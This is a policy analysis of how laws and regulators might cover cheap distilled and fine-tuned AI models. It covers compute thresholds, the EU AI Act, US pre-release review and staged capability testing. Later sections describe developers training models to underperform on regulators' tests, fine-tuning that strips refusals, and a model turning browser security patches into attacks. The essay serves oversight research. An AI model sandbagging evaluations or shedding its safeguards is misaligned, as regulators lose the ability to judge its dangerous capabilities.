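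| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Declared lineage | Capability at release | Rules it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 139.9 (OpenAI's o1: 142.8) | EU general-purpose |
| R1's 32-billion student, January 2025 | Base 3.5 × 10²⁴, fine-tuning unknown | Qwen2.5 base, R1 as teacher | 72.6% on AIME 2024 (R1: 79.8%) | None for the modifier |
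| s1, early 2025 | Base 3.5 × 10²⁴, fine-tuning about 2 × 10¹⁸ per pass | Qwen2.5 base, Gemini as teacher | Over 50% on AIME 2024 | None for the modifier |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | None declared | 140.8 (GPT-5: 150.0) | EU general-purpose |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Kimi K2 | 145.6 (GPT-5 Pro: 150.2) | EU general-purpose |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Unknown | Own pretraining, teachers disputed | 95 days behind | EU general-purpose, probably systemic risk |
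| Motif 3, August 2026 | Unknown | 70% of its data from Nvidia's Nemotron collection | Unknown | EU general-purpose, almost certainly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 64 days behind | Probably the same as K3 |

None of these models is known to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, so the revenue and spending tests don't matter for DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi. OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer because of its other models, but gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of the compute that would bring the model under a large frontier developer's duties.

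R1 is the best argument against using compute as a filter. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published six months earlier, took 11 times as much compute and scored 11 points lower. Llama is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and R1 is well below it, but a regulator looking for capable models would want R1 on the list ahead of Llama. The closed model Grok 3 took about 100 times R1's compute and scored 139.2, slightly less than R1. This comparison somewhat favors R1, because the version of Grok 3 that Epoch tested doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

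R1 also casts doubt on the EU's one-third rule. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133.1. Turning it into R1 added only about 6% to the compute but nearly 7 points to the score, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores barely overlap. The rule doesn't apply here because DeepSeek modified its own model. Another company doing the same would have used a fifth of the compute needed to trigger the rule, and so would have had no duties as a provider. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, not from a stronger teacher, so a rule aimed only at distillation wouldn't have covered it either.

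### Kimi K3 and the EU threshold

It is harder to tell whether K3 passed 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. By the usual formula, its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). The same amount of data would put K3's pretraining just below 10²⁵ FLOP, at 9.7 × 10²⁴.

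But the EU also counts reinforcement learning, and K3 had a great deal of it. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes practice tasks run in 51 million sandboxes (small, isolated virtual computers). K3 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold. It would need training on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the American one.

Uncertainty about K3's total compute also affects anyone who modifies the model. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, trained a coding agent from K3's weights with reinforcement learning. If another company did the same and sold the result in the EU, but couldn't estimate K3's compute, it would use one of the Commission's fallback thresholds. With K3 classed as a model with systemic risk, the company could train on about 5.3 trillion tokens before it became a provider.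 Without that classification, the limit would be 53 billion tokens. The limit is therefore 100 times higher when the base model is classed as having systemic risk, although a company that exceeds it has heavier duties. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, as in the example model, would stay under both limits.

In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) notes that DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while K3's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement if they sell access to the model. K3 therefore probably doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption from documentation duties, while DeepSeek's R1 does.

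Motif 3, from a small South Korean company, shows how distillation can happen indirectly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes pretraining on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. Other models wrote or rewrote part of that text, so Motif could benefit from those models without buying any of their answers. Because the data is public, the EU's count leaves out the compute used to generate it. Training on that many tokens would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP only if the model used more than about 130 billion parameters per token.

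### The gap between open and closed models

A small developer can start from any available open-weight model, so the gap between those models and the best closed ones roughly determines how far behind a cheap model has to be. By Raschka's measure, flagship open-weight releases are two to six months behind the closed frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 130 days, K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026 and now the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

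Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index, which showed an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish.

These figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gap could be larger on private tests because developers tune models for public ones, deliberately or not, or because models trained on another model's answers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. The analysis doesn't establish which explanation is right. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and the companies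 may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is longer in hacking than in general ability, but still short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were visible in the source code but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. So whatever a law requires of the first closed model with a dangerous ability, a model with much the same ability may be free to download within a year.

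### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

None of the thresholds above depends on whether a developer had permission to use its teacher models. The public argument about open-weight models has largely been about permission, and accusations of unauthorized use are also the main evidence of which teachers the leading Chinese developers used.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The totals were very uneven:

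- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on operating a computer.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000, which included asking Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It also said some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these claims because the logs are private. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it published. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

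Even if every number is right, the logs show only who collected answers, not how those answers affected a particular model. The case against MiniMax comes closest to showing an effect. Anthropic detected the traffic while MiniMax was still training, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek's number is too small to explain much of the company's general progress, though 150,000 well-chosen gradings could still help with reinforcement learning.

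Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. Its complaint is about fake accounts, breach of its terms and the loss of safeguards in the copied models. Fortune (2026) noted how hard it is to say where standard industry practice begins.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports that less than a week later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Kratsios didn't say what the information was. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation in the same week, so it was objecting to Moonshot's conduct, not to the technique.

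China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge. It said that Chinese companies have not distilled American models and that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The second claim is true, but it is in tension with the first.

The release dates limit what Fable can have contributed to K3. By Raschka's timeline, Claude Fable 5 became public on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released K3. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but far too little to pretrain a model of K3's size. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, unless it had earlier access. K3 also didn't catch up with Fable on Raschka's index. When its weights came out, it matched the level that closed models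 had reached in late April.

Lambert's doubts about how much distillation matters get some support from codepointer's account of K3, which attributes the model's strength to a more efficient design for handling long texts and to reinforcement learning on an enormous scale. Moonshot AI claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. But this evidence doesn't show whether distillation happened, because a developer can do excellent engineering and also train on Claude's answers.

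Later reports strengthened the case that Moonshot had used distillation. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). In November, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work and that it had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. An anonymous source is weak evidence, but this one had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's case.

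Training on these exchanges would hardly count toward a compute threshold. If each of the 23 million exchanges was as long as Lambert's estimates for the February traffic imply, they total between 200 and 600 billion tokens. Training K3 on all of them would have taken less than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold. New York's repealed clause covered only student models smaller than their teachers, so it might not have covered a model as large as K3 either.

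### Chips as a limit

Reporting from November 2026 suggests that a shortage of chips slows developers down, which it wouldn't do much if distillation were enough on its own. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A US rule that took effect on 19 November could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

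The rule closes a gap in the export controls that let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in other countries, though they couldn't easily import them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that rented Nvidia chips were decisive for K3. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 H100s.

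All of these forecasts come from insiders, and the same insiders blame part of Z.ai's delay on better defences against distillation, so nobody can separate the two causes, which probably work together. K3.1 Pro came out after Anthropic had strengthened its defences and was closer to the frontier than K3 had been, but Moonshot may have collected the answers it needed months before.

Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times as large. If that is true, reusing an existing model is one way around a shortage of chips.

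The new limit constrains the makers of base models far more than it constrains those who build on them. At the speed assumed for the example model, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, but they could do all of the example's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in under six days.

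## Triggers based on measured capability

DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher than a closed model that took about a hundred times as much computation to train. A regulator could find models like R1 by using a capability-based trigger, which applies rules based on what a model can do rather than on compute or revenue. The EU has one as a back-up to its compute threshold. The US government has had one for hacking skills since the summer of 2026, though it is voluntary and its details are secret.

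### How the EU can designate a model

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this definition, but the provider can rebut this presumption, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains.

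No presumption applies to a model below the compute threshold, so the Commission has to justify designating it. The Commission can start on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII, and can designate it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The provider then has the same duties as if the model had crossed the threshold. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs new and objective reasons.

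Only one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII is directly about capability:

| Criterion | The example model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 32 billion, small by 2026 standards |
| Quality or size of the training data | 36 trillion tokens in the base, plus 10 billion tokens of frontier models' answers |
| Training compute | About 70% of the threshold |
| Kinds of input and output | Text only |
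| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and use of tools | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Reach among EU businesses, with a presumption of high impact from 10,000 registered business users | Possibly zero, because people who download weights don't register |
| Registered end users | Possibly zero, for the same reason |

The second criterion is relevant to derived models because it covers the quality of the data as well as its size. The Commission could argue that a million filtered answers from frontier models deserve more weight than their token count alone would give them. No other rule now in force gives a regulator a basis for that argument. The last two criteria work badly for open-weight models, since a model can have a million copies in use and no registered users.

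The one-third rule is another obstacle, because the Commission would first have to argue that the example's developer is a provider. There seems to be no public record of the Commission designating any model below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is unclear how much evidence it would require or how long designation would take.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on a framework for categorising general-purpose models by testing them across a range of cognitive abilities, so it measures breadth as well as level. This suits derived models better than counting parameters or users, because the tester only needs the finished model. A student model trained only on mathematics answers might reach the frontier in quantitative reasoning but fall well short elsewhere. A profile of abilities would show this gap, which a single score could hide. But somebody still has to decide how many abilities must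 reach the frontier before the whole model counts as advanced, because Article 3(64) doesn't settle that.

### Three places to draw the line

The EU's relative standard is one of three designs, and they would treat the same cheap model quite differently.

| Design | What the example model would have to do | What happens as the frontier moves |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute line for a dangerous capability | Perform the dangerous task, whatever other models can do | The line stays put, and smaller and cheaper models cross it each year |
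| A line relative to the frontier | Come close enough to the best models of the day | The line rises, and older models drop below it without becoming safer |
| A score on a general index | Do well on average across many benchmarks | The line stays put until the regulator resets it, and more models cross it |

#### An absolute line

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have standards officials, national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define absolute hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal models them on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The biosafety comparison suits derived models well, because a dangerous virus needs the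 same containment whether the sample was cheap or expensive to obtain.

Absolute thresholds are easiest to write for hacking, because a tester can put a model in an isolated copy of a network and see whether it breaks in. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn visible Firefox security fixes into working attacks, and that task could serve as a legal test with little change. Thresholds for biology are harder to write because testers won't let a model help an amateur make a pathogen to see whether it works. They use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks instead, and then argue about what the results imply.

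The wording of a capability trigger also matters. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk partly by a model "providing assistance not otherwise publicly available" in making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This sensibly excludes help that anyone could find in a library, but it could also exclude help from derived models. Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model in March that gives weapons help not available elsewhere, and a second company's derived model gives the same help in June. By then the help is publicly available, so the second model arguably adds no catastrophic risk under this definition. Cheap derived models will usually come second, so a capability trigger that borrowed this wording would lose much of its force after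 the first bad release.

An absolute line can also become too strict over time. If defenders use AI to fix most of the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, a model of that strength will be less dangerous in 2028, and the regulator ought to raise the line. To do so, it would need evidence about defences, which a test of the model alone can't provide.

#### A relative line

The coverage of a relative threshold depends almost entirely on the margin allowed behind the leader. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the index that Raschka uses. A 40-point margin would cover K3.1 Pro and any fine-tuned version that scored no more than 9 points lower. A 20-point margin would exclude K3.1 Pro, and would cover a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning added at least 11 points.

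A regulator could instead define the margin in time, and cover any model that matches what the best public closed model could do a set number of months earlier. If the lag is measured on the day a model's weights are released, a six-month rule would cover K3.1 Pro (64 days behind), K3 (95 days) and Amazon's Ergo (175 days). A three-month rule would cover only K3.1 Pro, because K3 was a few days too far behind.

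The trigger wouldn't cover the example model under any of these margins. Its base has the same size and training data as a Qwen model from spring 2025, and a fine-tune that adds two or three points to its test scores won't make up for a year and a half of progress. The trigger might cover a model built from K3.1 Pro.

A regulator with a few dozen technical staff should look most closely at models with unprecedented capabilities, so it makes sense to set the trigger relative to the frontier. But this is a poor way to define danger, because a model that could plan a serious cyberattack in January can still do so in December, when it may be well behind the frontier. For example, flagship open-weight models have been two to six months behind the frontier at release, so under the EU's reassessment rule, a provider that waits six months after designation can point out that the frontier has moved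 on, even though the downloaded copies will be as capable as before.

#### A score on a general index

A general capability index is the simplest trigger to administer, but it can't reliably separate models that score close to the threshold. Suppose a regulator in 2025 had set the threshold at 140 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8, would have been over it, and DeepSeek's R1, at 139.9, just under. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since the uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 overlapped slightly even though their scores were nearly seven points apart.

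An index can also hide the dangerous capability a regulator is looking for, because it averages scores. Training a model only on software exploits may lower its average, and removing its refusals leaves the average about the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while people are using it, describes a proposal for a weighted framework that accounts for several sources of capability besides compute. Weighting doesn't solve this problem if a low value on one factor can offset a high value on another. The regulator would need a rule that one sufficiently dangerous score is enough to trigger regulation, and that rule would be an absolute threshold.

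### A definition that an agency keeps up to date

In an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, should define what counts as a frontier model. Congress would tell CAISI to base the definition on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, consult companies, and update it regularly. Maldonado argues that compute no longer works as a threshold, partly because distillation and other techniques can give a smaller model a larger one's abilities. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold was meant to cover a handful of models, but the article also cites a projection by Epoch AI that over 200 notable models will pass it by 2030.

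An agency can move faster than a legislature. The FRONTIER Act would have let an official raise its thresholds but never lower them, and CAISI would have no such limit. The weak point is Maldonado's aim of keeping the category to a relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional rules. Keeping the category small and covering every model that warrants such rules are two goals, and they conflict if dangerous capability becomes cheap. If 500 models can one day help to make a biological weapon, a definition based on risk would cover all 500, but one designed to stay small would cover perhaps the top 20 and leave out the cheap derived models.

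CAISI would also need much more money and staff. An earlier federal proposal would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre through fiscal year 2029. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that CAISI already develops evaluation methods, including some for tracking how American and foreign models compare, but has no regulatory authority. The foundation would not give it any, and would have CAISI supply shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

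### Review before release in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model is covered, in consultation with other officials. The order contains no figure for compute, revenue or spending.

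The steps that follow from the decision are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and they can choose those partners together. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for publishing an AI model.

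The administration seems to have gone further in practice than the text does. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

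The administration has since added a nonbinding accord with the leading companies. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

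On paper, the executive order is the American rule best able to reach a cheap derived model, because it depends on nothing except what the model can do. In practice it would probably miss one:

- The benchmark is only about cyber skills, so a model with a dangerous command of biology wouldn't qualify.
- The 30-day window assumes that a developer releases a model to a few partners first. Someone who uploads weights releases to everybody at once.
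- A small developer has no way to guess whether its model is near a classified score, and no duty to ask.

The last of these bothers critics on both the left and the right. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from both sides wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies got. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. This would improve the decisions, but it wouldn't tell a start-up whether it needs an assessment.

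A regulator has reason to keep some of a test secret, because a developer who has the questions can train its model on the answers. But the regulator can still publish the skills it tests, the threshold score and a set of practice questions, and withhold only the questions used in the actual test, much as examination boards do.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this requirement would formalise what the administration already does. Independent verification organisations would check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.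 Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

For derived models, the definition of a covered model matters more than any of this, and the public descriptions leave it open. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A derived model can be dangerous without being among the most advanced, so it matters a great deal whether the legal test uses "advanced" or "dangerous". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises "real guardrails on frontier models" but doesn't define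 frontier models. If either bill adopts the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the example model will fall below it by a factor of about 14 and won't be covered, whatever it can do.

This kind of oversight also suits large companies better than small ones. Evaluators can work inside six companies, but not inside every start-up and university group that fine-tunes a model. Approval before release has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for CAISI to test models before release, points out that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up, and the institute was considering about five frontier laboratories.

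### Testing before anyone knows whether the rule applies

Compute and revenue have a great advantage over capability as triggers because a company knows them without running any tests. Under a capability trigger, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires an evaluation. This could mean testing a very large number of models, since Hugging Face alone hosts 1.86 million.

The usual answer is to test in stages. Every model in some broad group takes a cheap screening test, and only those that score near the capability threshold go on to a full evaluation with expert testers and realistic tasks. Compute thresholds already work this way, with a FLOP count as the first stage. A short test would replace that count.

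The test needn't cost much. Suppose it has 500 questions and the example model writes 10,000 tokens on each. By the formula for generating text, that takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 13 minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed for training. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a tenth of that speed the test takes a little over two hours and costs less than $5. A regulator could screen all 851,000 Hugging Face models with at least 200 downloads for about $4.3 million, at $5 each.

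Tests of hacking ability cost more, because the model has to work through long tasks with tools. Each Firefox attack by GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000. At that price per model, testing the same 851,000 models would cost $851 million. Testing only the 2,875 most popular ones would cost about $2.9 million, which is affordable, but an attacker could use one of the untested models.

A better way to narrow the group is to test the base models. A regulator could test the strongest few dozen open-weight models and require a screening test only from people who build on those near the capability threshold. This would excuse nearly everyone who adapts a small model to an ordinary task. It would miss a weaker base model that had improved a lot through further training, but the public experiments suggest that large gains mostly happen in models that start far below the frontier and stay there. Developers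 would also need to know which base model they had, which may be difficult because many people fine-tune a copy of a copy.

Full evaluations would remain the bottleneck. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 derived models take the screening test and 20 of them exceed the capability threshold. If the test catches 90% of these dangerous models and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest, it sends 18 real cases and about 200 false alarms to full evaluation, and misses two dangerous models. These rates are invented and fairly generous, yet the regulator would still need to carry out over 200 full evaluations to find the 18, or about 12 for each one found.

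### Where staged testing goes wrong

Distillation can inflate a model's test scores, because a student trained on a strong model's answers to benchmark-like questions gets good at those questions but may be much weaker on anything unfamiliar. This may partly explain why open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones. Specialisation has a similar effect. CTGT's adapted version of gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi K3 on a finance test, so a regulator who screened with that test alone would have sent the wrong model for full evaluation.

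The direct harm from an inflated score is only an unnecessary evaluation. The indirect danger is that a regulator swamped with false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold for all models, including those whose scores are real. Keeping the test questions private would reduce the problem, though they need regular replacement.

Small differences between a derived model and its base are hard to measure. If a model gets half the questions right on a 500-question test, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Distillation typically adds two or three points to a strong model, so the screen could easily fail to detect it. Cutting the margin to one point takes about 9,600 questions. The test would still cost under $100 to run, but someone has to write that many good questions and keep them private.

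Weak elicitation is the more serious problem. Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it tools, good instructions and many attempts. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts. A screening test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and can easily tell which attempt worked. Ansari suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶, though these figures are only illustrative. A capability score depends on the effort put into the test as well as on the model, and a cheap test by definition involves little effort.

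Refusals make a screening test underestimate what a model can do. A model that declines to answer questions about malware will get a low score in a cyber test, but a cheap fine-tune can later remove the refusals. The test therefore has to measure the model's capability with refusals removed. Developers can also keep a model below the threshold in other ways, such as training it to do badly on the kinds of question the regulator is known to use. If developers run the screening test themselves, the regulator will need to repeat some of the tests.

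Capability triggers also create uncertainty for honest small developers. A company can calculate that its training will take 10²¹ FLOP before it buys any answers from another model, but it can't predict how well its own model will perform. If the threshold is set relative to other models, whether the model is covered can also change after release because of something another company published. Lawyers and investors dislike this uncertainty, and large companies can bear it more easily. A law could reduce it with a safe harbour. A developer whose model scores clearly below the threshold on the official screen, and who keeps the results, would face no penalty unless the regulator later told it that the model needed more testing. This would work well only if the threshold were absolute, or at least fixed for a year at a time.

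None of this helps if the test result arrives after the weights are public. The fine-tuning in the example takes less than a day on 64 chips, while the government review in the executive order can last 30 days. A developer who publishes on the second day could be distributing copies for four weeks before testing ends. The EU can designate a model after release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to screen them before uploading the weights, and the regulator must be able to finish a full evaluation quickly enough that honest developers are willing to wait.

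## Evaluation duties for derived models

Once a rule covers a derived model, the regulator has to decide how much testing to require. Repeating every test of the base model wastes money if the new training changed little, but a regulator who relies on the old results could miss a new danger.

### Reusing another model's results

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, has a detailed rule on evaluating derived models. Signing the Code is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it would apply to the example model only if the Commission designated that model as having such risk. A signatory can skip some work by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, including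 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its provider has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted if the signatory built the model, or has its weights and everything else a full assessment would need.
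- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then not create any materially different way of causing harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from increases too small to affect the risk. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make it more dangerous. A signatory that is unsure must allow a wider safety margin.

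If the model passes, the signatory doesn't have to hire independent evaluators, give outside researchers free access after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. If it passes for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The signatory still has to run its own evaluations and report to the AI Office before release. If the reference model later stops counting as safe, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

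This works well for a light fine-tune of one known parent. If a company fine-tunes a fully assessed open-weight model to write insurance letters, and the model's hacking and biology scores don't rise, paying outside experts to repeat the parent's tests would reveal very little. Other industries have similar rules, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* includes generic drugs and aircraft modifications among its case studies. In the US, a generic drug maker can rely on the original drug's clinical trials if it shows that its copy acts the same way in the body.

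The example model, with one base and four teachers, fits the rule badly. Its base, a Qwen model from spring 2025, could perhaps serve as a reference model. It was on the market before the Code, so it meets the first condition even if nobody ever tested it for dangerous capabilities. The Code is unclear about whether a reference model must itself have systemic risk, which this base doesn't. But the developer bought the teachers' answers to raise the base's scores. If the hacking or biology scores also rise, the comparison fails, as it should.

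The developer can't use closed teachers as reference models, even if its model is weaker than all four teachers and their providers have assessed them fully, because it doesn't have their weights and knows little about their design. A company that sells access to a model can also block dangerous requests and close accounts, which nobody can do once the weights are public. A student with public weights can therefore be riskier than its teacher even if it is less capable at everything.

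The condition about known differences also gives developers a reason not to examine their teacher models' answers, since a developer who never does will know of fewer differences. The safety margin is supposed to compensate for this, but the Code doesn't specify how wide it should be.

### Why safeguards get lost

Some of a closed model's safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, are outside its weights. A developer who buys the model's answers to train a student model doesn't get these safeguards. The closed model's own refusals rarely end up in the student's training data either, because a developer who wants worked solutions discards answers that don't contain one. The remaining examples may include no refusals for the student to imitate.

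A derived model inherits the base model's refusals through its weights, but further training can weaken them. The fine-tuning objective does not preserve behaviour that the examples never show, and a model learns its refusals in a much shorter training stage than its general knowledge. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also cites research on merged models, in which one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe.

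Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, formalize how distillation can produce a student model that nearly matches its teacher's useful capabilities but differs greatly in the properties that keep it governable, such as consistent refusals. They propose designing models whose capabilities depend on internal stability constraints, so that a student couldn't easily copy the capabilities without the constraints. The proposal is theoretical, and they haven't tested it on a frontier model.

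The evidence is strongest for inherited weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI further trained the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b so that it refused almost no unsafe requests. Its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA held up. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After more training, including some on biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

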